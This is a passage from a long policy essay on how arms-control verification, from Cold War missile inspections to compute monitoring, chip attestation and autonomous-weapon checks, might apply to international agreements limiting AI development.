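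The powers could also have avoided the trade-off over land forces by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, since nobody would then have had to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman mention this possibility in a note and admit that their model doesn't cover it. Such a ban would have meant giving up motor transport, just as a ban on all advanced AI chips would mean giving up their civilian uses.

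### Satellites and a factory gate

In 1951 the CIA concluded that thorough, unrestricted inspection under a general disarmament agreement would leave the Soviet Union less chance to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It therefore recommended limits on inspection.

The same problem helped defeat the Freeze, a 1964 proposal to hold American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defenses at their existing levels. Washington publicly called for extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. In private, American officials also found them unacceptable, because Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defenses. But without inspections, the United States couldn't have verified Soviet compliance.

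SALT I succeeded on similar subject matter in 1972, after satellite photography had improved and the negotiators had adjusted the limits to what it could show. The agreement covered launchers, meaning silos and submarines, instead of the missiles the Freeze would have covered, which satellites could not reliably count. But Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union also opposed the Freeze because it was behind in numbers in 1964, and it had largely caught up by 1972. Better satellites made an agreement possible to verify, but Moscow may have wanted one because the two sides were nearly equal.

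The talks on intermediate-range missiles started in 1980 with an American demand for inspections at any missile-related facility, at any time. Moscow refused, believing that the inspectors would study Soviet weapons in general. American officials could make such demands with little risk as long as they expected a refusal, and Coe and Vaynman report that some proposals of the period were insincere for that reason. But in April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive verification, and his chief negotiator offered to let inspectors inside the missile factories, although the Americans were asking only to station them at the gates.

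The United States now had to consider allowing Soviet inspectors into its own plants, near stealth technology and advanced radar. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. Officials joked about a "Fruit Loops" proposal, under which the Soviets could have inspected a breakfast cereal factory.

The solution was a device that collected less information. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 in the same plant, and their first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that checked the dimensions of the second stage without anyone opening the container. Inspectors could tell which missile was leaving and learned little else about it. Both sides accepted the system knowing it would miss some violations.

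Politics in Moscow had also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would reveal how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and Gorbachev may have welcomed inspections as a way to supervise them. The agreement therefore followed technical and political improvements that came at about the same time, so the case can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

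### Whether domestic politics explains more

Many specialists put more weight on domestic politics. Perkovich's *No Losers* attributes the collapse of Cold War arms control to domestic politics that punish compromise, as well as to new technologies and rivalries among several powers.

Coe and Vaynman reply that American hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections had revealed nothing except cheating, both governments could have ended the quarrel by adopting the level of inspection that the most suspicious group wanted. To the claim that some leaders preferred nuclear superiority to arms control, they similarly reply that even those leaders should have wanted superiority at the lowest possible cost, which a deal could provide.

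The reply works only against critics who sincerely doubt the verification. No inspections would satisfy a critic who opposes the agreement for other reasons and uses verification as the respectable argument. A state also won't easily accept a deal that preserves the other side's superiority.

The historical evidence is also less complete than it may seem. The three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of all arming, which shows that the problem arose in large and varied rivalries, but not that the trade-off caused that much arming. Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from governments that objected to inspections they had demanded or might have been expected to demand. In 1984, for example, the office of the American defense secretary wanted a chemical weapons treaty to allow unimpeded inspections of government facilities, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the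 intelligence agencies objected that the United States couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to inspections in Antarctica, where its military had few secrets, which it would not have done if it had rejected inspectors on principle.

### What monitors would learn from a declared training run

The theory seems discouraging for AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that verification needs more access when a technology's military uses are harder to distinguish from its civilian ones. They infer that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, except for superintelligence, where they think an agreement could survive poor monitoring. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, objects that arms control was designed to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industrial inputs such as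 computing power, chip factories and energy. Some of those inputs can still be counted, however.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China promise to declare in advance any training run on covered chips that exceeds a set amount of computation. Larger runs remain legal if the parties declare them and allow monitoring, so each side gets a warning of what the other is doing, but neither has to stop. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws on Coe and Vaynman and on the 1963 failure to agree on inspections for a complete nuclear test ban.

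National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and request supervised access if they didn't match. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leader that expected one would have no reason to give warning.

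To confirm that a run stayed under the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data moves between them and what the training job involves. From the answers they could also work out

- how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, and where its bottlenecks are;
- which data centers do work for the military or the intelligence services;
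- how a leading laboratory organizes the process that its competitors most want to copy.

Summaries would reveal less information, but they would still reveal some. A series of reports on total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable the country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will be ready.

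A government could try to protect itself by keeping military clusters out of the agreement. The nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where weapons testing had reportedly taken place. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice on the grounds that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. But cheaters go where the monitoring is weakest, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest point. Exempting military clusters would leave a serious gap, because a state could secretly train a model on one.

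### Why better analysis raises both detection and exposure

AI itself makes the trade-off unstable, because software that can find signs of a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also find other things in them. Suppose, in the earlier numerical example, that inspection data give A a 25 percent chance of detecting a violation and raise its conflict value by 0.4. A deal is possible. If better software doubles both figures, the chance of detection rises to 50 percent, but the increase in A's conflict value is now 0.8, which is over the limit of 0.72, so B refuses.

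B also can't take back records once it has handed them over, and A could analyze them again in five years with a much stronger model. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by the most that a rival might learn from it using future systems.

Daley describes how this can become a cycle. The inspected state fears spying and restricts its data, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and makes the fear of spying worse. Daley takes the point about opponents from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but does not determine which one is right. Some objections to an AI agreement will identify real gaps, and others will come from people who describe every imaginable evasion as proof that the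 agreement is worthless.

Better analysis software helps an agreement most when a state applies it to what it can already see of a rival, but it can hurt when applied to what the rival has to hand over. A state can analyze satellite photographs whether or not its rival signs anything, so the rival exposes nothing more by making a deal that relies on them. SALT I benefited from this, and Coe and Vaynman suspect that the growth of satellite and electronic surveillance explains why arms agreements became more common in the later twentieth century.

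### Separating the compliance signal from the secret

Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. The verification system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, because an inspector's promise to ignore unrelated information isn't enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

Engineers would first specify who might try to extract secrets and how. They would then measure how much each device or report reveals, including when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. The rules would limit how long anyone could keep the records. Daley has in mind tools such as cryptographic proofs that show a chip followed the rules without revealing details of the job it ran.

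The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory met part of this requirement because it measured a single feature that separated the legal missile from the banned one. An AI agreement would need a comparable feature. If states had to declare large runs, the amount of computation might serve, but there is no similar measure of what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* observes that attempts to reverse-engineer the inner workings of models are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

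An independent monitor might also filter its findings by reporting only whether each state complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could escape the trade-off in principle, but both states would have to trust the monitor to be honest and secure. The UN teams in Iraq had this role, and the CIA reportedly penetrated them. Daley's joint technical body would be an equally attractive target for Chinese and American intelligence.

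There is little evidence that filtering can work for AI. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says this doesn't establish that filtering would work for a whole system facing a hostile state. Under stated assumptions, a cryptographic proof limits what its own messages reveal, but it doesn't affect what an intelligence agency learns from power lines, informants or stolen chips. Governments must still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and much of the technical literature assumes they have already done so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, assumes committed support from key decision-makers.

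Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to start testing candidate verification systems now, through parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, and to measure how much secret information the systems leak as carefully as how well they detect violations. He cites the scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions before governments adopted a test ban treaty that used them. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. The missile scanner examined only one type of object, and the Soviets and Americans had agreed on it, but it still led to a dispute after its treaty took effect. The Soviets accused the Americans of collecting images several centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

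## What can be checked in military AI, and what cannot

The scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked because the banned missile and the permitted one had different dimensions. For many technologies, inspectors have no such difference to measure. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and argue that two properties determine how hard it is to verify a limit. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, states need more monitoring. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one use can learn about many others.

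### From missiles to weapon software

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles, so American analysts had trouble telling what a rocket was for. Over the next decade, the Soviets moved their missiles into silos and built larger rockets for space, which they launched from well-known centers. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made missile limits easier to verify, independently of any improvement in satellites. Long-range missiles also had few uses, so watching them revealed little about the rest of the armed forces.

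Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since one plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, its sites are mostly separate from others, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Biotechnology has been both hard to distinguish and widely used in civilian industry since the 1950s. Researchers handle some of the same microscopic agents for medicine and for weapons, and large industries depend on the work. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they also place drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and modern space technology in it. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

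Vaynman and Volpe leave out components such as microprocessors, so they don't classify data centers. By their criteria, a data center would probably fall in the dead zone too. The building where a company trains a chatbot looks just like one where it trains a military model, and much of the economy depends on such buildings. But inspectors would need to tell the two apart only if an agreement limited military training specifically. If it limited all large training runs, they would need to know how much computation a run used, whatever its purpose, but civilian companies would have to accept the limit as well.

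Satellite images cannot show whether a state is following a rule against machines choosing their own targets, because the rule governs what a weapon's software does, and software has no size or shape to photograph.

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five technologies that they themselves placed in the dead zone. They also set aside politics to isolate the effect of technology. The forecast is most convincing for weapons and less so for limits on training, where negotiators can write rules that apply whether or not the purpose is military.

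### Checking a declared data center

War on the Rocks considers computation the most straightforward thing about advanced AI to monitor, because data centers and their power supplies are visible from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divides the job in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what its owner reported, and they must also rule out computing that nobody declared. The paper proposes six layers of verification:

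- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Inspectors could start immediately with the simpler work of visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes any, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A chip count shows how much computing a site could do, but not what the chips were used for.

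To check what a data center was used for, inspectors need records of each computing job. An operator could keep the records secret and hand over only cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from them. A commitment doesn't disclose the record, but if the operator later changes the record, the two no longer match. Inspectors would then choose some jobs at random and rerun parts of them in a data center that both sides trust. Any computing they can't account for could have been used to violate the agreement.

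A rough calculation shows that inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a large site's computing to enforce a limit on AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for comparing computing power, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the calculation assumes that a training run achieves 40 percent of that. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 would allow about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of secret training, half the proposed limit. At a site ten times larger, the same 5 percent would allow five times the limit.

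Power meters could help detect large AI training runs. In such a run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center and searched for this rhythm with a method borrowed from sonar. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

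They then tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation for the same result. This is promising for a cheap device that the monitored state doesn't control. But the data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. Even at the one-day test's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, daily tests of 1,000 honest data centers would produce about one false alarm a day.

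Kimpson and colleagues cite two other tests from 2026 that took measurements closer to the chips. In one, researchers used a fast probe clamped to a chip's power cables to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. The other test used the chips' own sensors and reached 98 percent, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest jobs when researchers disguised them. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that an agreement would often give inspectors such close access.

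### Whether to trust the chip

In hardware attestation, a chip reports its location or the software it is running, and signs the report with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could forge the reports. To check location, the chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly how far it was from each server. Some leading AI chips already have related features, known as confidential computing, which let two parties run an agreed calculation on secret data and see only the result.

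Rival governments may not trust these features. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to believe that Nvidia had left no backdoor for American intelligence, and the United States would have to believe that Huawei had left none for Chinese intelligence. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rivals would trust commercial suppliers to resist any government, including their own.

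Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence, puts the monitoring in the network instead. Simple network taps would copy the traffic between chips and compute commitments to it. The operator would keep the traffic, but inspectors could later demand a random sample, which the operator would feed into an isolated computer that released only the agreed answer. Each tap could combine processors from different suppliers and compare their results, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

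Cankaya expects that knowing how much computation went into a model will not be enough to enforce detailed rules about how states develop and use AI. The taps would also record enough to identify each job. A mismatch might come from a faulty chip as easily as from cheating, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler restriction that doesn't require access to the operator's code. Engineers could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run existing models for customers, because text contains little data. But they could not efficiently train a large model together, because training requires chips to exchange much more data.

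*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a full version of any of its six layers could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would be stronger. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, only one in 64 would escape all six. The layers would not be fully independent, though, since employees loyal enough not to report a violation would probably also lie about it in an interview.

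### Computing power that nobody declares

Even perfect monitoring of declared data centers would not rule out undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five well-known American companies own more than 70 percent of AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A state would need only a small fraction of them for a secret program.

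Satellites can find the largest data centers. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 can fit in a 12-meter container.

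Satellite images can also correct companies' accounts of their data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two AI data centers, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with what companies had announced. It reports discrepancies between the images and the announcements, so inspectors could not safely rely on company timelines.

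Those limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its data centers, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. They warn that their figure of 10,000 for detecting unhidden sites comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

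How much this matters depends on the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, one with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, one with 10^25 and two with 10^27. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, an undeclared site would reach those limits in the following times.

| Undeclared H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
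| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A stricter limit on computation requires much better detection. If the limit is 10^27 operations, inspectors can mostly ignore small sites, because even a very large site would need most of a year to exceed it. At 10^24, a site too small for satellites to recognize could break the agreement in a month. A site with 10,000 chips would need only three days, so inspectors would have to find it before the run began to have time to respond.

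Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about tracking new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

American export controls have not achieved this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. An agreement that China signed might do better, since Chinese officials would have promised to help enforce it. But the first declaration would have to cover many chips with missing or false paperwork, and Beijing might hesitate to list equipment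 it had obtained in violation of American law.

Smuggling also leaves evidence in trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, Epoch published that analysis in September 2026, long after many of the chips would have been put to use.

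Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site could escape notice, not how likely inspectors are to find one, so nobody can put their result directly into the formula for deterring cheating. Under Gan's payoffs, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of timely detection. Suppose power meters let inspectors catch 87 percent of violations at declared data centers, but inspectors would catch only 30 percent (an invented figure) at hidden ones. A cheater would use a hidden site, and the agreement would fail to deter it.

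### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability is C₀ today and halves every h months, then after t months it is

C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every 12 months, a rate invented for illustration. After three years, a developer could stay within a limit of 10^24 FLOP and train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The limit would therefore forbid models of that quality at first and allow them within three years, although nobody had changed or broken it.

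To keep the same abilities out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP and find smaller sites. A job that once needed 10,000 chips for three days would need only 1,250. Satellites can usually detect a site of the larger size but probably can't detect one of the smaller size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Monitoring chips in declared data centers holds up better, because inspectors already know where those centers are.

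Growth in AI computing power makes verification harder. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so the same percentage of missing chips represents more computing power each year. New training methods may also make verification harder by letting developers spread one training run over many small sites.

Scher and colleagues would restrict both computation and research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* lists 28 mechanisms that might help verify the research restrictions, including some for finding covert projects. Research is probably harder to monitor than training, because a few people can develop an important idea without a large data center, though they may need one to test it.

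Negotiators could instead limit what a model can do, for example by capping its score on a hacking test. Inspectors would then have to be sure they were testing the right model and that the test measured the dangerous ability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) finds that AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. An agreement that slowed development might give evaluators time to catch up, but verifying it would require reliable tests from the start.

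### What is ready and what isn't

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion while assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across scattered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten sound more pessimistic mainly because they concentrate on sites outside the monitoring system, which Harack and colleagues leave largely to satellites and intelligence services.

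| Method | Present state | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, intelligence, site visits and chip counts | In use elsewhere or ready to start | None for basic inspections |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Relatively little preparation |
| Attestation by AI chips | Some features exist, but may not withstand a hostile state | Several years for new features to reach enough chips |
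| Power meters that recognize training | Simulated, with related tests close to chips | No estimate given |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Proposed | Under two years for one version |
| Network taps | Design stage | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| Neutral data center for rerunning secret jobs | Proposed | Within a few years, as part of a full system |

These development times come from researchers who want governments to build the tools, and they are counted from when a serious project is funded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the estimate of under two years for added processors, but also says that the vast majority of its methods need years of research first. It generally advises giving inspectors more access where the technology is missing. That could work technically, but governments would have to reveal what they are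 most reluctant to show.

### Weapons that differ only in their software

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, calling the verifiability of rules on them "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. A data center stays in one place and can contain monitoring equipment, but drones move, fight and sometimes fall into enemy hands, and their software is a military secret. Harack and colleagues expect the political obstacles to remain severe even with the best available methods.

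The same drone can run permitted or forbidden software, so inspectors would have to look inside it. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) describes three difficulties: AI runs invisibly, machine-learning programs are often too complex for people to understand, and states keep them secret. Many experts had concluded that an inspector would need to see all of a weapon's software, because an unseen part could control the rest.

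Mittelsteadt proposed that engineers divide a weapon's systems into "quarantine zones", which stay secret, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. The part that fires the weapon would be in a verification zone. Inspectors would trace where its commands came from and assume that AI might be issuing any that came from a quarantine zone, so they would not need to understand the secret software. They could also open the hardware to see whether it contained AI chips and what those chips were connected to.

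This reduces exposure, but it works only during the inspection. To extend it, Mittelsteadt suggested computing a hash of the approved software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. He also proposed attaching a device to record the faint radiation from the weapon's electronics, because unfamiliar software might produce a different pattern. He presented these methods as possibilities that engineers still had to investigate.

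If a tenth of a large fleet of drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who checked 50 drones at random would have a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9^50) of finding at least one that did. But the owner could load different software the next morning. More frequent inspections would leave less time for this in peacetime, though few armies would let an enemy's inspectors examine their drones during a war. Armies also update software for ordinary reasons, such as resisting new kinds of jamming, and every update would need another check.

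Vaynman and Volpe find that states could verify limits on early drones through their own intelligence, but that this became harder once cheap commercial models made military and civilian drones look alike. An agreement might still limit visible features such as size, range or the number of armed drones. Such limits would restrict an army's drones in general, including remotely piloted ones, but would not address whether the permitted drones chose their own targets.

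### Proof that a person decided

A rule that a human must approve an attack is even harder to check from outside, because a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or software chose its target. Timing can sometimes disprove human control. If a system attacks twenty separate targets within two seconds, nobody approved them one at a time. But slower attacks are only weak evidence of human approval, because software can be programmed to wait before firing.

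Inspectors could ask for the weapon's logs. Cryptographic commitments would prevent a government from rewriting the logs later, but couldn't establish that they were accurate when written. Even an accurate log would record only that an officer pressed a button, not how much thought the officer gave the decision.

In Mittelsteadt's verification zones, inspectors could trace the firing command to a person's console and so rule out a direct connection from the targeting software to the weapon. They would learn much less about whether the person was free to disagree with the software. They might watch exercises, read instructions and interview officers, but a government could train its forces one way and order them to act differently in a crisis. For nuclear weapons, inspectors would also have to examine some of the most closely guarded equipment a state has.

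Insiders could reveal more than any device. An officer ordered to let the machine decide could report the order, and an intelligence service might intercept it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple to start but uncertain in effect, because they depend on how many people know and how loyal those people are. Such programs may be less effective in secret military units, which presumably select for loyalty.

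Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should try to manage behavior instead. Other states can observe behavior, although they can respond only after the damage is done. This approach suits a promise not to attack hospitals or another country's nuclear command network, because the victim would often notice a violation, though it might not know whom to blame for a cyberattack. The approach is less helpful for a promise to keep humans in control, because a violation would happen inside the attacker's own command post.

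The table compares the evidence for each kind of agreement, with declared and undeclared computing in separate rows because they need different methods.

| Kind of agreement | Observable evidence | Access needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development limit: declared data centers | Chip counts, power use, job records, network traffic | Regular site visits and monitoring devices near the chips | Tampering, unexplained jobs and tools that nobody has tested at scale |
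| Development limit: undeclared computing | Cooling equipment, electricity demand, chip sales, customs records, informants | None for satellites and spies; help from chip makers and power companies for their records | Sites below about 10,000 H100s, and larger ones that a state conceals |
| Limit on autonomous weapons | Numbers and visible features of weapons; software only through inspection | Repeated access to firing controls, code and hardware | Software that the owner changes after an inspection |
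| Rule on human control | Exercises, speed of attack, logs, intercepted orders, testimony | Command posts, weapon systems and personnel | Whether a person really decided, and whether the practice would survive a war |

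## What states have demanded in past treaties and say about AI

If governments demand more proof when they have more to lose, treaties on the most dangerous weapons should have the strongest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this on 31 agreements from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
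- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections start automatically, or the inspected state can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the verification covers
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, such as satellites.

The first two features each have a weight of 2.0, and the next two 1.5. The last two count for less because the researchers considered them part of a treaty's institutional framework.

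| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear arms | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear program | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Unarmed observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
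| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on verification, on average, than agreements on low-risk ones. Danger seems to lead to more verification, but it leaves much of the difference between treaties unexplained. START I scores about 40 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention, although both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. Open Skies, which limits no weapons, scores higher than the average high-risk treaty.

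The gap may also depend heavily on a few treaties between Washington and Moscow. Suppose that 15 of the 31 agreements are high-risk and average 35 points. (The 15 and the 35 are invented.) Without START I, New START and the INF Treaty, the other 12 would average just under 30, and the gap would shrink from 14 points to less than 9.

These scores are rough. The researchers chose the weights and built an interactive tool that lets users try others. The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 for about 60 arms control professionals, junior researchers and students. At least one result looks wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, yet it scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its leading members send observers to any station at any time. A government worried about cheating would surely rank the Antarctic Treaty higher.

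The scores also record what states accepted, which may be much less than they demanded. The 1964 proposal to freeze American and Soviet missile forces has no score because it never became a treaty. If states demand more access for the most dangerous weapons than their rivals will give, many of the strongest demands never produced a treaty, and the 14-point gap may understate how steeply demands rise with the danger of the weapon.

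Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union were equally motivated and able to demand verification from each other. That explanation fits the three highest-scoring treaties but not the Iran deal, under which only Iran accepted limits and inspectors at its nuclear sites. Iran was seeking relief from sanctions, so outside pressure can apparently produce strong verification too.

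### Whether inspections need trust or doubt

Politics also seems to explain when states accept inspections. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. Nearly 40 percent provide none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two, New START, expired in February 2026. Nuclear weapons were as destructive in 2005 as in 1995, so danger can't explain the drop. Wan, Tefera and colleagues think that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable.

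In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman catalogs about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and finds that states are more likely to sign one when they become less sure of their rival. This uncertainty often comes from the rival's domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest suggests that the rival's policy might change, without revealing how.

The effect depends on what a state believed beforehand. Two states that expect each other to cooperate may not bother with a formal agreement. If one of them becomes less predictable, the other hedges by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that expect each other to cheat normally make no agreement. If they become less sure that the other will cheat, an agreement becomes worth the risk because the rival might comply, but only with intensive monitoring in case it doesn't.

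The formula for a potential victim of cheating gives a similar pattern. The table keeps Gan's values of 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for an open race, and adds an invented value of −4 for being cheated. Vaynman does not use these numbers.

| Change in a state's view of its rival | Suspicion of cheating | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that it will comply | 10% | none |
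| Less sure, but still expects compliance | 30% | 30% |
| Less sure, but still expects cheating | 70% | 87% |
| Confident that it will cheat | 90% | 97% |

A state that starts out trusting its rival goes from needing no monitoring to needing a little. A state that starts out hostile goes from needing inspectors to catch 97 percent of violations to needing them to catch 87 percent. That is still a high standard, but it lets inspectors miss about four times as many violations. The lower requirement could make an agreement possible where none was before.

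Vaynman opens with the example of the INF Treaty. In September 1987, verification was at the top of the list of unresolved treaty issues that President Reagan's advisers brought him. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Soviet officials had doubts too. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses would affect American policy. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped them reach agreement.

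It's unclear from the 1990s whether trust or doubt matters more, because the collapse of the Soviet Union brought plenty of both. Vaynman's explanation also can't be sufficient, because the 225 agreements she counts come to fewer than one a year, while new leaders and political crises are far more common. A state that wants intensive monitoring may still find the exposure too risky. Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues in February 1988 that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness they required of the Soviets against its effect on American security.

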